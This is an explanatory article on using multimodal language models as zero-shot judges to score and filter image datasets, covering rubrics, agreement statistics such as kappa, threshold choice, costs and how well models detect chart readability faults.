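# Multimodal models as zero-shot judges for scoring and filtering image data

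## What does it mean to let a model score and filter images?

People who build image datasets usually start with far more images than they want, and many are poor. A common way to filter them is to have a general-purpose multimodal model score every image, then keep those with high scores. A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text (also called an MLLM, VLM or LMM in papers).

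Suppose a team has a candidate pool of 100,000 figures from scientific papers and wants a few thousand clean ones for a test of chart reading. One person spending ten seconds on each figure would need about 278 hours to review them all. Instead, the team writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with scales and descriptions. For example, the rubric might rate readability from 1 to 10, where 10 means that every label is legible at print size. The team sends the model the rubric with one figure at a time, and the model returns a score. The team keeps the figures that reach a chosen score, called the threshold. The share it keeps is the pass rate, so a team that wants 5,000 figures out of 100,000 needs a pass rate of 5%.

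A model that scores or filters images is a zero-shot judge if it works from written instructions alone, with no training or worked examples for the rating task. A fine-tuned judge is trained for the task. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes this distinction between prompted and fine-tuned judges. It finds that prompted judges struggle when the task needs more specialist knowledge than a prompt can hold, while fine-tuned judges often do badly on kinds of material that were not in their training data.

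The filter can make two kinds of error. A false keep is an image that the filter keeps but careful human reviewers would reject, such as a clear, attractive chart with the wrong unit on its axis. A false reject is an image that the filter drops but the reviewers would have kept. Someone may eventually notice false keeps because they remain in the finished dataset, but the team won't know how many false rejects there were unless it checks the discarded images. Filter precision is the share of kept images that reviewers also accept, so it reflects false keeps but not false rejects.

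*SciFig* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a filter of this kind, but with yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. The team wanted diagrams that explain the method of a computer science paper, and started from 5,570 papers. GPT-5.2 located the section on the method, and the team used the captions to pick out the matching figure. A fixed rule then removed images under 200 by 200 pixels and images with extreme shapes. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Pro each judged whether the remaining figures accurately depicted the text, and a single "no" was enough to discard a figure. That left 2,632 papers. Sixty AI researchers reviewed the figures from these papers, two to a figure with a third to settle disagreements, and kept 2,219. The filter's precision was therefore about 84%, with 413 false keeps. Some of the 413 may have failed on visual quality or readability, which the reviewers checked but the models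 were not instructed to check. We don't know how many good figures the models discarded, because the reviewers saw only those that the models had passed.

### Where the practice came from

Automatic image filters are older than multimodal judges. In *LAION-400M* (2021), Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues built a public set of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They first dropped images smaller than 5 KB and captions shorter than five characters. They then scored the remaining pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and texts into vectors in a shared space, so that the vectors for a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and they discarded every pair below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. *CLIPScore* (2021) used the same comparison as a general measure of caption quality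 that doesn't require a human-written reference caption.

Later projects used different thresholds. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) lists 0.28 for the English part of LAION's next dataset. The benchmark *DataComp* (2023) set the pass rate instead, testing the top 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of its pool. Keeping the top 30% of the same pool gave a threshold of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger version. Scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced them, and a threshold copied from another paper may not suit a different model.

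A more basic limit of CLIP similarity for figures is that it measures how well a text and a picture match, and can't be used to check whether the tick labels are legible. *Data Processing Techniques for Modern Multimodal Models* (2024) surveys other filters of the period, which judged an image by its resolution, its source or how beautiful human annotators found it, and none of which can take a rubric.

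Rubrics came to image scoring from work on text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied language models as graders of chatbot answers and popularised the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge". Their best judge, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. When they added a few worked examples to the prompt, the judge gave the same verdict after the order of the answers was swapped 77.5% of the time, up from 65.0%. But the examples made each call four times as expensive and might have introduced new biases, so they kept the zero-shot prompt as the default.

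A month later Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, used such a judge to choose data. They asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each of 52,002 training examples for a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 5, looked at the histogram of scores, and set the threshold at 4.5. That kept 9,229 examples, a pass rate of just under 18%. In symbols, the kept set is

$$S = \{x \in V : G(x, p) \geq \tau\},$$

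where $V$ is the candidate pool, $G(x, p)$ is the score that judge $G$ gives item $x$ under the rating prompt $p$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Put an image in the place of $x$ and this is the filter that the team with 100,000 figures has in mind.

The image version soon followed, in November 2023. *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, to grade computer-generated pictures out of 100: 40 points for relevance to the prompt, 30 for visual clarity and 30 for getting the objects right. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the approach its usual name and a first large benchmark. On that benchmark, models came closer to people's judgments when picking the better of two answers than when giving scores.

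Over the same period, researchers also trained models specifically to filter data. *Finetuned Multimodal Language Models Are High-Quality Image-Text Data Filters* (Wang, Mrini and colleagues, 2024) trained a multimodal model to replace CLIP similarity and reported better downstream models. *Trust the Model* (2025) similarly trained a very small model and kept only pairs that scored 9 or more, which cut 20,000 pairs to 3,500. These filters are not zero-shot judges, so their results do not necessarily carry over to a model that has only a prompt. *DOSE* is closer to zero-shot judging because it selects training data with off-the-shelf models and no task-specific training.

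### Three tasks under one name

"MLLM-as-a-judge" covers at least three different jobs, and it is easy to borrow evidence about one of them to defend another.

In one, the judge rates each image without comparing it to others. *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models rate published computer science figures from 1 to 10 on visual clarity, layout, fit with the caption, fit with the paragraphs that cite the figure, and risk of misleading the reader. Models can judge clarity and layout from the picture alone. The other criteria also involve text, though the score is still for the figure. Because a fluent caption can raise the visual scores, one of the paper's setups sets the clarity and layout scores in a separate call before the model sees any caption.

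A model can also rate an image against a reference. *Figures as Programs* (2026) reproduces the prompts of a benchmark in which the judge receives a machine-made diagram and the one a human drew for the same paper. It returns one of four verdicts: the machine-made diagram is better, the human's is better, both are good, or both are bad. The judge also gets the paper's method section when judging faithfulness, but only the caption and the two images when judging readability. The benchmark treats readability as a minimum standard that a diagram fails only if it has severe problems, while *SciFigQual-Bench* rates the nearest criterion, visual clarity, on a ten-point scale, so results reported as "readability" in different papers can measure rather different things.

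The remaining job is to rate an answer about an image. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), several models answer a question $q$ about an image $v$, and the judge scores each of the answers $r_1, \ldots, r_K$ from 1 to 5, picks the better of two, or ranks them all. The judge grades the answer, not the image, so a correct answer about an ugly, barely legible chart should earn a 5. *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, the 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, also covers this job. Its roughly 17,000 items are answers from models, and its human ratings are of answers.

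A dataset filter nearly always rates the image by itself, since figures gathered from papers come without a reference version. Results on grading answers are still somewhat relevant, because a model that misreads a chart is unlikely to detect that the chart is wrong. But high agreement on an answer-grading benchmark is weak evidence that a model can filter images for readability.

### Measuring agreement with people

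The usual way to check a judge is to have people rate some of the same images and compare the scores. The result depends a good deal on the statistic used. If a reviewer rates five figures 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the judge gives each exactly one point more, their scores have a correlation of 1 but never match.

Exact agreement, the share of images with identical scores, is zero. Mean absolute error, the average distance between the two scores, is 1 point. Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, is 1. Rank correlation (commonly Spearman's or Kendall's), which depends only on how each set of scores orders the images, is also 1. If the judge had instead given 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the uneven spacing would lower Pearson correlation to about 0.89, but rank correlation would still be 1.

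Whether the extra point matters depends on how the team selects figures. If it takes the top two, the judge's and reviewer's scores give the same pair. If it keeps every figure that scores 8 or higher, the reviewer's scores leave two figures and the judge's leave three. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains, for ratings of faces, that choosing the highest and lowest items requires raters to agree only on the order, while choosing items above a preset score requires them to agree on the actual values.

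Intraclass correlation has versions for both needs. It is based on reliability, which *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* describes as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. The consistency version ignores a constant offset between raters and equals 1 for the five figures. The absolute-agreement version counts the offset as error and equals 0.83. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) explains that a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of systematic error, such as a judge that always scores slightly too high.

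These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. Two useful ones are the human ceiling, which is the agreement that human raters reach with each other, and the result of guessing the same score every time. Deng and colleagues supply both for 1,200 published figures, each rated by at least three trained annotators. Most of these figures score around 8, so always guessing 8.13 lands within one point of the annotators' average on 87.9% of them, with a mean absolute error of 0.565. Their best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol working in three separate calls, does somewhat better, at 93.4% with an error of 0.418. It can also rank the figures, with a rank correlation of 0.598, while a constant guess cannot and would be worthless as a filter.

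Two annotators came within one point of each other on only 71.5% of the figures, but this isn't directly comparable to the judge's 93.4%, because the judge's target was an average over several people, which is steadier than any one person's score. When Deng and colleagues compared single annotators with the average of the others, the typical error was 0.70. The constant guess also has a smaller error than that, so on this pool, having a smaller error than a human rater doesn't show that a judge works.

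Chance-corrected agreement deals with lucky matches more directly. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if both raters handed out their labels at random, each at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for anything worse. Scott's pi is the same except that it assumes one shared rate for both raters, and Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to several raters and missing ratings.

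A model's grades can have a good rank correlation with human grades but a very low kappa. In *Toward Automatic Relevance Judgment using Vision–Language Models for Image–Text Retrieval Evaluation*, Yang and Lin asked GPT-4V in January 2024 how well images suited sections of Wikipedia articles, and compared its grades with those of professional assessors on a three-step scale. When they used the model's grades to rank 16 image search systems, the order matched the human one with a Kendall correlation of 0.4, but kappa on the individual images was only 0.08. GPT-4V put 1,310 images in the top grade. The assessors agreed on 227 of them, about 17%, and judged half of the 1,310 not relevant. Errors on single images can average out when ranking whole systems, but not when filtering, which requires a decision about each image.

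### One hundred images

Now let a model and a careful human reviewer each decide, for the same 100 images, whether to keep or drop.

| | Human keeps | Human drops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps | 82 | 13 | 95 |
| Model drops | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The model and the human agree on 82 + 2 = 84 images, so exact agreement is 84%, which is only slightly above chance. The model keeps 95% of the images and the human keeps 85%. Two raters who kept images at those rates without looking at them would both keep 0.95 × 0.85 = 80.75% and both drop 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%. Chance agreement is therefore 81.5%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815), or about 0.14.

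The reason is in the row of drops. The human rejected 15 images, and the filter caught 2 of them and wrongly kept the other 13. It removed 5 images in total, 3 of which were fine. Filtering therefore raised the share of good images only from 85% to 86.3% (82 of 95). At the same rates, a team filtering 100,000 figures would have paid for 100,000 calls to the model, thrown away 3,000 good figures, and still have 13,000 bad ones in the set. Keeping every image would have matched the human's decisions 85% of the time, one percentage point more than the filter did.

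A good filter can also agree with a human 84% of the time. If 50 of 100 images were bad, and the model and the human both kept 42, both dropped 42 and each kept 8 that the other dropped, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. The filter would have caught 42 of the 50 bad images. The two cases differ in how common bad images are. When they are rare, nearly all of the agreement comes from good images that are easy to keep.

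Some researchers distrust kappa because of this sensitivity. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, reports a case where two sets of ratings matched exactly on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings fell in one category. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for test sets that are lopsided by design. It instead reports raw agreement along with PABAK and Gwet's AC1, two measures that do not drop so sharply when most ratings fall in one category. On the 100 images above, PABAK would be 0.68 and AC1 about 0.80.

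The complaint seems fair for the legal summaries, since raters should say that nearly all of them are good if that is true. But a filter is meant to find the bad images, and coefficients of 0.68 and 0.80 are hard to defend for a filter that missed 13 out of 15. Kappa's 0.14 reflects that performance much better, but it is unstable with so few drops. If the model had caught three more of the bad images, kappa would have been 0.37. The four counts in the table are more informative than any of these coefficients, provided that the human sample contains enough rejected images to make the count of correct drops more reliable than the 2 here.

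## How is such a filter built, from rubric to threshold?

Most teams first remove obviously unusable images with simple rules, then send the rest to a multimodal model with a rubric, extract the scores from its replies, combine them, and keep the images whose combined score meets a threshold. The choices at every step affect which images are kept, but papers tend to include the least detail on where to set the threshold.

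### Cleaning before judging

Rules come first because they take almost no compute per image and can catch many faults without a model. For images drawn by a program, the most useful rule is to run the program and check that it produces an image. To train a model that turns charts back into code, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ChartCoder*, had GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, write 200,000 Python programs that draw charts. Without using a judge to score them, they ran the programs and dropped those that failed or drew faulty charts, such as ones with far too many tick marks, which left 160,000.

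Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Graphics Program Synthesis via Dual Self-Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, used both rules and a judge, and the rules removed far more. They were building SciTikZ-230K, a set of 230,000 scientific diagrams with code in TikZ, a drawing language for LaTeX documents. They started from 310,000 pieces of code and required each to compile within ten seconds. About 120,000 failed at first. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, repaired about half of these using the error messages, and the team discarded the other 60,000. Further rules removed about 8,000 more, including very long programs, images over 15 times as long as they were wide, code that depended on missing files, and near-copies of code already in the set. The same Qwen model then acted as the judge and removed a little over 20,000. It passed about 92% of the diagrams it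 judged, but the rules had already removed the worst fifth of the original pool.

Figures collected from papers often have no code to run, so rule-based checks can catch fewer problems. *REChart* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) extracted 854,484 figures from the source files of papers and had Qwen3-VL-Flash answer the easy question of whether each one was a chart. That left 622,672 images for the more demanding steps.

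### The ChartCoder rubric

Zhao and colleagues published one of the more detailed rubrics for chart quality. The model scores each chart on four criteria, for a total of up to 100 points.

| Criterion | Maximum | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 25 | Simple, clear design without complex decoration; harmonious colours with enough contrast to separate the data groups; clear legends and labels in a suitable size |
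| Readability | 30 | Clear title, axis labels and legend; curves and annotations that are not too dense and do not overlap; a logical layout |
| Reproducibility | 30 | A design that common tools can replicate; data with clear sampling methods, units and formats; deductions for missing data or context; no overly customised or complex elements |
| Simplicity of data presentation | 15 | Concise, intuitive presentation; no excess of curves, points or annotations; focus on the main data |

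All four criteria reward simplicity, although the simplicity criterion itself has the lowest maximum. The aesthetics criterion rewards a simple design, the readability criterion penalises dense curves, and the reproducibility criterion penalises complex elements. A crowded chart with twelve curves, the kind many scientific papers need, can therefore lose points four times for the same property. A team that filtered on the total score would tilt its dataset toward plain charts, perhaps without meaning to.

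Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o score about 8,000 of their finished charts, but they did not use the scores for filtering. Instead, they compared the average with that of real charts from the ChartMimic benchmark. Their own charts averaged 77.32 (standard deviation 4.04) and the real ones 78.96 (standard deviation 3.96). They concluded that the two sets were of broadly the same quality. Comparing two averages takes no threshold, and an error on a single chart hardly affects the result, so this use demands much less of the judge than filtering does.

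Later teams mostly wrote their own criteria, although the rubric looks ready-made for a filter. The closest link is in *VisCodex*, where Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) included 164,000 of the ChartCoder charts in their training data as they were. They used GPT-4o to score only a separate batch of charts, collected from GitHub, for "aesthetic and functional quality".

### What the judge sees

The judge needs to see everything the rubric refers to. Lin and colleagues give their judge both the image and its code, because their first criterion, correctness, is whether the two match. Liu and colleagues likewise ask whether the image reflects the logic of the code. Neither criterion can be applied to a pool of images without code.

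Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Training Data Synthesis for Improving MLLM Chart Understanding*, generated their own charts, so they knew each one's intended theme and panel layout. They gave GPT-4o the theme when it rated semantic coherence, which is how well the parts of a chart fit one subject. For the visual clarity of a chart with several panels, they gave it the layout, so a legible chart could lose points for having four panels when six were intended.

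The prompts also differ in how much they define. Yang and colleagues describe every point on their scale of 1 to 5. For visual clarity, 1 is an essentially unreadable chart, 3 is a chart with moderate problems such as mild clutter or a misleading scale, and 5 is a chart free of errors. Lin and colleagues describe each criterion in some detail but leave the numbers from 0 to 5 undefined, and Liu and colleagues define only the top of their scale, where 10 means "production-ready". If a prompt doesn't define a 3, the effect of requiring at least a 3 depends on how the model uses that score, which could change with the model's next version.

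Instructions about tone may have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues tell their judge to act as a "strict curator". If this makes the model take one point off every score, a fixed threshold will keep fewer images. It's therefore safer to settle the prompt's wording before choosing the threshold, and to publish the two together.

### Getting the scores out of the reply

A model replies in text, and a script has to extract the scores from it. Yang and colleagues make this easy by asking for a single line with the word "Rating" and a whole number, with no explanation. They score clarity and coherence with separate prompts.

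Lin and colleagues let the model write any text first, but the last line must be a JSON object, a standard format for structured data, containing only the five scores and their total. A script can then discard everything but that line. The script should also check that each score is in range and add up the scores itself, since a language model can get the sum wrong. The range is unclear in this case, because the paper describes the scores as running from 1 to 5 while the prompt allows 0.

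Liu and colleagues request the most detailed reply. After analysing the chart, the model lists specific issues for each criterion, gives a score from 1 to 10, and marks it as a pass or fail. The list makes rejections easier to check, because a reviewer can look in the chart for a listed issue, such as an overlapping label. But the prompt does not specify which scores count as a pass, so a 6 with a pass and a 7 with a fail are both valid replies.

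Some replies will break the format however clear the instructions are. A script that records these as zeros will throw out good images because of errors like a missing bracket. Asking the model again takes little compute, and if the second reply also fails, a person can review the image.

It also helps to store the separate scores, not just the final decision. Lin and colleagues later used theirs to find harder examples for a further round of training, selecting diagrams that had scored above 3 for complexity.

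### Sums and floors

The simplest way to combine several scores is to add them up. Take two charts on the ChartCoder scale and a cut of 75.

| | Aesthetics (25) | Readability (30) | Reproducibility (30) | Simplicity (15) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart A | 25 | 28 | 8 | 15 | 76 |
| Chart B | 19 | 22 | 22 | 11 | 74 |

Chart A passes because its high scores on other criteria make up for its poor reproducibility, while Chart B fails despite having no serious weakness. If the team wants charts that a model can turn back into code, the filter should probably keep Chart B and reject Chart A.

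A floor is a minimum score for a single criterion. If the team requires at least half the points on each criterion, chart A fails on reproducibility, where it has 8 and needs 15. Chart B meets every floor, and the team could now lower the threshold for the total score to accept it.

A sum does guarantee something about each criterion, but not much. If criterion $i$ has a maximum of $m_i$ and the total must reach $\tau$, the lowest score that can pass on that criterion is

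$$s_i^{\min} = \max\Big(0,\ \tau - \sum_{j \neq i} m_j\Big).$$

With a cut of 75, a chart can pass with 5 out of 30 for readability, or with 0 for aesthetics. To guarantee 15 out of 30 for readability through the total score alone, the team would have to raise the cut to 85. Based on the averages that Zhao and colleagues report, and assuming their scores roughly follow a bell curve, a cut of 75 would keep about 72% of their charts and a cut of 85 about 3%. A floor of 15 on readability gives the same guarantee and rejects only the charts that fall short of it.

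The SciTikZ rule uses both methods. Lin and colleagues score correctness, layout, readability, scientific plausibility and visual complexity, and write the kept set as

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{final}} = \{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{filtered}} : S_{\text{total}} > \delta_{\text{total}},\ \ s_{\text{comp}} > \delta_{\text{comp}},\ \ \min(s_{\text{corr}}, s_{\text{lay}}, s_{\text{read}}, s_{\text{sci}}) > \delta_{\min}\}.$$

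Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{filtered}}$ is the pool after the rule-based cleaning, $S_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of the five scores, and each $\delta$ is a threshold. A diagram needs a high enough total, a high enough complexity score, and a high enough score on the weakest of the other four criteria.

In the appendix, the total must be at least 18 out of 25, correctness must be above 2, and every other score must be at least 2. Because all scores are whole numbers, these rules match the formula with thresholds of 17, 1 and 1, except that they add a stricter minimum for correctness.

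The floors reject some examples that the total would let through. A diagram with 2 for correctness and 5 for everything else has a total of 22, well above the cut, but the rule rejects it because its code doesn't match its picture well enough. A flawless drawing of a single circle might get four 5s and a 1 for complexity, for a total of 21, and the rule rejects that too. The circle is fine as an image, but the team set a complexity floor because it wanted training examples that go beyond toy examples.

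The floors are fairly low, though. A diagram that scores 5 for correctness, 5 for layout, 4 for plausibility, and 2 for both readability and complexity totals exactly 18 and stays in. When selecting benchmark candidates for expert review, Lin and colleagues raised the floor to 4 on everything except complexity, where they lowered it to 1. A clean, very simple diagram can therefore qualify for the benchmark, which has a tier of easy items, but fail the training-data rule.

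The main argument against floors is that they rely on single scores, which are noisier than totals. If a judge scores one criterion slightly too low and another slightly too high, the errors partly cancel in a sum, but the low score can still fail a floor. If a team sets four floors, each of which wrongly fails 5% of the good images, and the errors are independent, the filter loses almost 19% of the good images. The loss is smaller if the same images tend to fail several floors. A sensible compromise is to set floors only on the criteria essential to the dataset and let the others trade off against each other.

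### Averages, verdicts and repeated attempts

Yang and colleagues average their two ratings, which has the same weakness as a sum. A chart rated 3 for clarity and 5 for coherence averages 4, the same as a chart rated 4 for both, even though the first may have a misleading scale.

Pass-or-fail verdicts avoid this if an image must pass every criterion. *SciFig* applied the same principle to judges instead of criteria, discarding a figure if either of its two judges rejected it. But verdicts can't be adjusted afterwards. If a team stored only verdicts and finds its filter too lenient, it has to change the prompt and pay for every call again, whereas with numerical scores it could raise the threshold and rerun a script in seconds.

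Liu and colleagues used a judge's verdicts to decide which images to retry with another model. They had 622,672 chart images from papers and needed code to go with them. A model wrote code for each image, the code drew a new chart, and the judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, passed or failed the result. Qwen3-VL-32B also wrote the code in the first round, and 118,577 charts (19%) passed. The failures went to a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which succeeded on 37% of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then succeeded on 68% of the rest. In the end 521,338 charts (84%) had code that passed. The low pass rate in the first round is mildly reassuring, since the model was judging its own work and still failed most of it.

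This is an efficient way to keep images that a simpler filter would discard, but it gives the judge three chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly passes one bad result in ten and its errors are independent, a chart that none of the models can reproduce has a 27% chance of getting through.

### Where to put the cut

A threshold can be a fixed score, as in the SciTikZ rule, or depend on the rest of the pool. Yang and colleagues keep a chart only if its average rating is above the pool's mean. This rule kept 10,535 of 16,829 charts, or 63%.

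A cut at the mean adjusts for a harsh or lenient judge, but it doesn't account for how good the pool is. If half the charts average 5 and the other half 4.5, the filter discards the second half, although those charts are nearly perfect. If the averages are 2 and 1.5 instead, it keeps the 2s, even though a 2 for clarity means significant flaws that hinder understanding. Adding a batch of terrible charts would also lower the mean and could let through mediocre ones that failed before.

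Jiang and colleagues instead fixed the number of images to keep. They collected 129,000 plotting scripts from GitHub, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a consistent style, and removed scripts that failed to run or produced blank, badly sized or corrupted images. GPT-4o then scored the charts, and they kept the top 46,000. This method is convenient for a team that knows how much data it needs, but like a cut at the mean, it ignores the overall quality of the data. It can also leave ties at the cutoff. If 30,000 charts score 9 or 10 and another 40,000 score 8, the team needs 16,000 of the 8s but can't use the scores to choose them.

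| | Judge | What it judges | Scores | Cut | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-235B | Diagram with its code | Five, from 0 to 5 | Total of at least 18, with floors | About 92% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Chart with its intended theme or layout | Two, from 1 to 5 | Average above the pool's mean | 63% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-32B | Redrawn chart with its code | Four, from 1 to 10, each with a verdict | Pass, in up to three attempts | 84% |
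| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Chart drawn by a cleaned script | Aesthetic and functional quality | Top 46,000 | At least 36% |

These pass rates are weak evidence of which judge is strictest, because the pools and the cleaning before the judge were so different. The last rate, 36%, is a minimum because it counts the 46,000 scripts as a share of all those collected, including some that the rules removed before GPT-4o scored any.

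The papers give little justification for their cuts. Lin and colleagues call their rule stringent but don't explain why the total should be 18 and not 17 or 20. Yang and colleagues say their cut at the mean ensures charts of at least average quality, which is true by definition. Jiang and colleagues describe the top 46,000 as high-quality without explaining why they chose that number. Liu and colleagues let the model decide what passes. They also ran a second filter on edited versions of their charts, with four scores of up to 25 points each. It accepted 567,049 of roughly 1.56 million edits, but the only stated condition is that an edit had to meet "the required standards".

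Two of the teams checked the results by hand. Lin and colleagues reviewed about 1,000 diagrams, a random 5% of those their judge had rejected, and found that the vast majority deserved rejection. Few filters get this useful check, which suggests that the rule isn't too strict but can't show whether it is too lenient. Liu and colleagues inspected 1,000 random pairs to verify their judge but don't give an agreement rate.

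None of the four papers describes using human ratings to choose the threshold. The *AlpaGasus* and LAION-400M teams looked at their data before setting one, and *DataComp* compared several pass rates. A team could go further by having people rate a sample of images, called a calibration set, and setting the threshold at the lowest score where reviewers still accept, say, nine images out of ten. A few hundred images spread across the range of scores would be enough for a rough estimate.

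### What it costs

Yang and colleagues report spending $27.90 per 1,000 images on the filter and a step that corrects the size of each figure. Judging therefore cost at most 2.8 cents per image, for two ratings from GPT-4o at 2025 prices. Filtering and size correction cost about $470 for their whole pool, out of roughly $2,145 for the entire dataset.

A team that generates its own images also pays for the ones it rejects. Yang and colleagues spent about 5 to 12 cents on each chart, depending on whether it had one panel or several. The 6,294 charts they rejected therefore cost between $330 and $730 to produce, which is in the same range as the cost of the filter itself.

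At the same price, the team with 100,000 figures from papers would pay at most $2,800, while a human reviewer would need 278 hours. Repeated attempts raise the cost quickly. The three rounds that Liu and colleagues ran could have required up to 1.44 million verdicts, or about $40,000 at that rate. They used an open-weight judge, which they could run on their own hardware instead of paying per call.

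## Can a model tell from an image whether it is readable and reproducible?

Some criteria refer to things visible in the image, such as labels on both axes, but others depend on information that is usually missing from it. For example, Zhao and colleagues include clear sampling methods in the ChartCoder criterion for reproducibility, but few charts show how the data were collected. Readability is mostly visible, although papers define it in quite different ways. Reproducibility is harder to see, but a team can test it by having a model redraw the image.

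### Three ways to define readability

Yang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *AIDABench*, use a checklist. Their benchmark tests how well AI agents analyse office data, and Gemini 3 Pro judges the charts that the agents draw. For readability, it sees only the chart and gives a 1 or a 0 for each of eight items:

- Titles and labels are clear, concise and in the right place.
- The layout is organised and uncluttered.
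- Colours are distinct and, where possible, suitable for colour-blind readers.
- Axes have correct labels and proportional scales.
- The chart type suits the data or task.
- Fonts are readable and legends line up properly.
- Data labels and annotations are clear and don't overlap.
- The main point is immediately apparent.

The readability score is the share of items that the chart satisfies. It makes up 30% of the chart's total score, and a separate correctness check makes up the rest.

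Most of these items are visible, but the judge can't fully assess whether the chart type suits the task, because the readability prompt doesn't include the task. It has to guess the chart's purpose and main point from the chart itself. The prompt also assigns a 0 to anything the judge can't verify, so a plain line chart with no annotations could lose a point for annotation quality, depending on how the judge reads the rule. The judge agreed with experts more than 90% of the time, but that figure covers correctness and readability together.

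Zhu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *PaperBanana*, set a much lower bar. Theirs is the benchmark described earlier, which compares machine-made diagrams with human-drawn ones and treats readability as a minimum standard. The judge is Gemini 3 Pro, and its prompt lists seven faults that make a diagram fail:

- caption text, watermarks or needless duplicate labels inside the image
- text that overlaps other elements
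- arrows too tangled to follow
- tiny or inconsistent type
- low contrast
- a layout that wastes space
- a black background

If neither diagram has any of these faults, the judge should normally rate both as good. The last two faults affect how well a diagram fits into a paper more than how easy it is to read, since white text on black can be legible. A black background also fails the separate aesthetics criterion, so it counts against a diagram twice. On 50 cases, the judge's readability verdicts had a Kendall correlation of 0.45 with those of two human annotators, who settled their disagreements by discussion.

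A filter for broken images could use a list of faults like this one. The AIDABench checklist is better for ranking images that are already acceptable, though it has only nine possible scores.

*GENFIG1* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the legibility of opening figures from AI papers and of alternatives generated by models. It uses text-recognition software to locate the text in each figure, then combines the text's estimated font size and contrast with the background into one score. Separately, GPT-4.1 rates each figure's legibility from the figure and its caption.

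| Figures | Measured legibility | GPT-4.1's rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the papers' authors | 0.75 | 96.6 |
| Image generator, single prompt | 0.86 | 87.6 |
| Image generator, after planning the layout | 0.80 | 83.8 |
| Image generator, one region at a time | 0.87 | 89.5 |
| Model-written drawing code, single prompt | 0.34 | 87.0 |
| Model-written drawing code, after planning the layout | 0.42 | 84.3 |

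The human-made figures scored lower for legibility on the direct measure than all three sets from the image generator, but GPT-4.1 ranked them first. This may be partly because the two methods check different things. A large, crisp label full of spelling mistakes can do well on font size and contrast, but the GPT-4.1 prompt also covers typos and unclear annotations. Published figures may also lose points for small print.

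The figures made from drawing code had about half the measured legibility of the other generated figures, yet GPT-4.1 rated them about equally legible. Either GPT-4.1 missed small or faint text, or the direct measure of legibility was unreliable for these figures. Human ratings of legibility could settle this, but the nine experts in the study ranked the figures only by overall preference. GPT-4.1's legibility ratings had a Kendall correlation of 0.30 with those rankings, the lowest of its six criteria. Guan and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble recognising readable text, but perhaps people care little about small differences in legibility when they choose a favourite figure.

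Readability also depends on the size at which people will view the image. A label that is clear on a full screen may be illegible in a narrow column, so the rubric should specify a viewing size, and the judge should receive the image at a matching resolution.

### Which faults can a model find?

*Evaluating Compliance with Visualization Guidelines in Diagrams for Scientific Publications* (Rückert, Bloch and Friedrich, 2025) broke quality down into 13 factual questions, such as whether the horizontal axis has a label. The 1,010 diagrams it used came from medical and biological papers. The correct answers came from the dataset's existing labels where possible, and otherwise from two annotators.

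Five open models first tried to name the type of each diagram. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL did best, with an F1 score of 82.5%. F1 combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its reported cases that are real. ChartInstruct, the only model built specifically for charts, scored 3.6%, largely because it called 69% of the diagrams scatter-line plots.

They then tried five ways of prompting Qwen2.5-VL on the other questions. The table shows the best result for five of those questions, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

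| What the model had to detect | Real cases | Found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D effect | 35 | 34 | 0 | 98.6% |
| Legend | 479 | 474 | 28 | 96.6% |
| Missing axis label | 283 | 198 | 35 | 76.7% |
| Missing tick marks or tick labels | 218 | 134 | 229 | 46.1% |
| Compression artefacts | 270 | 1 | 1 | 0.7% |

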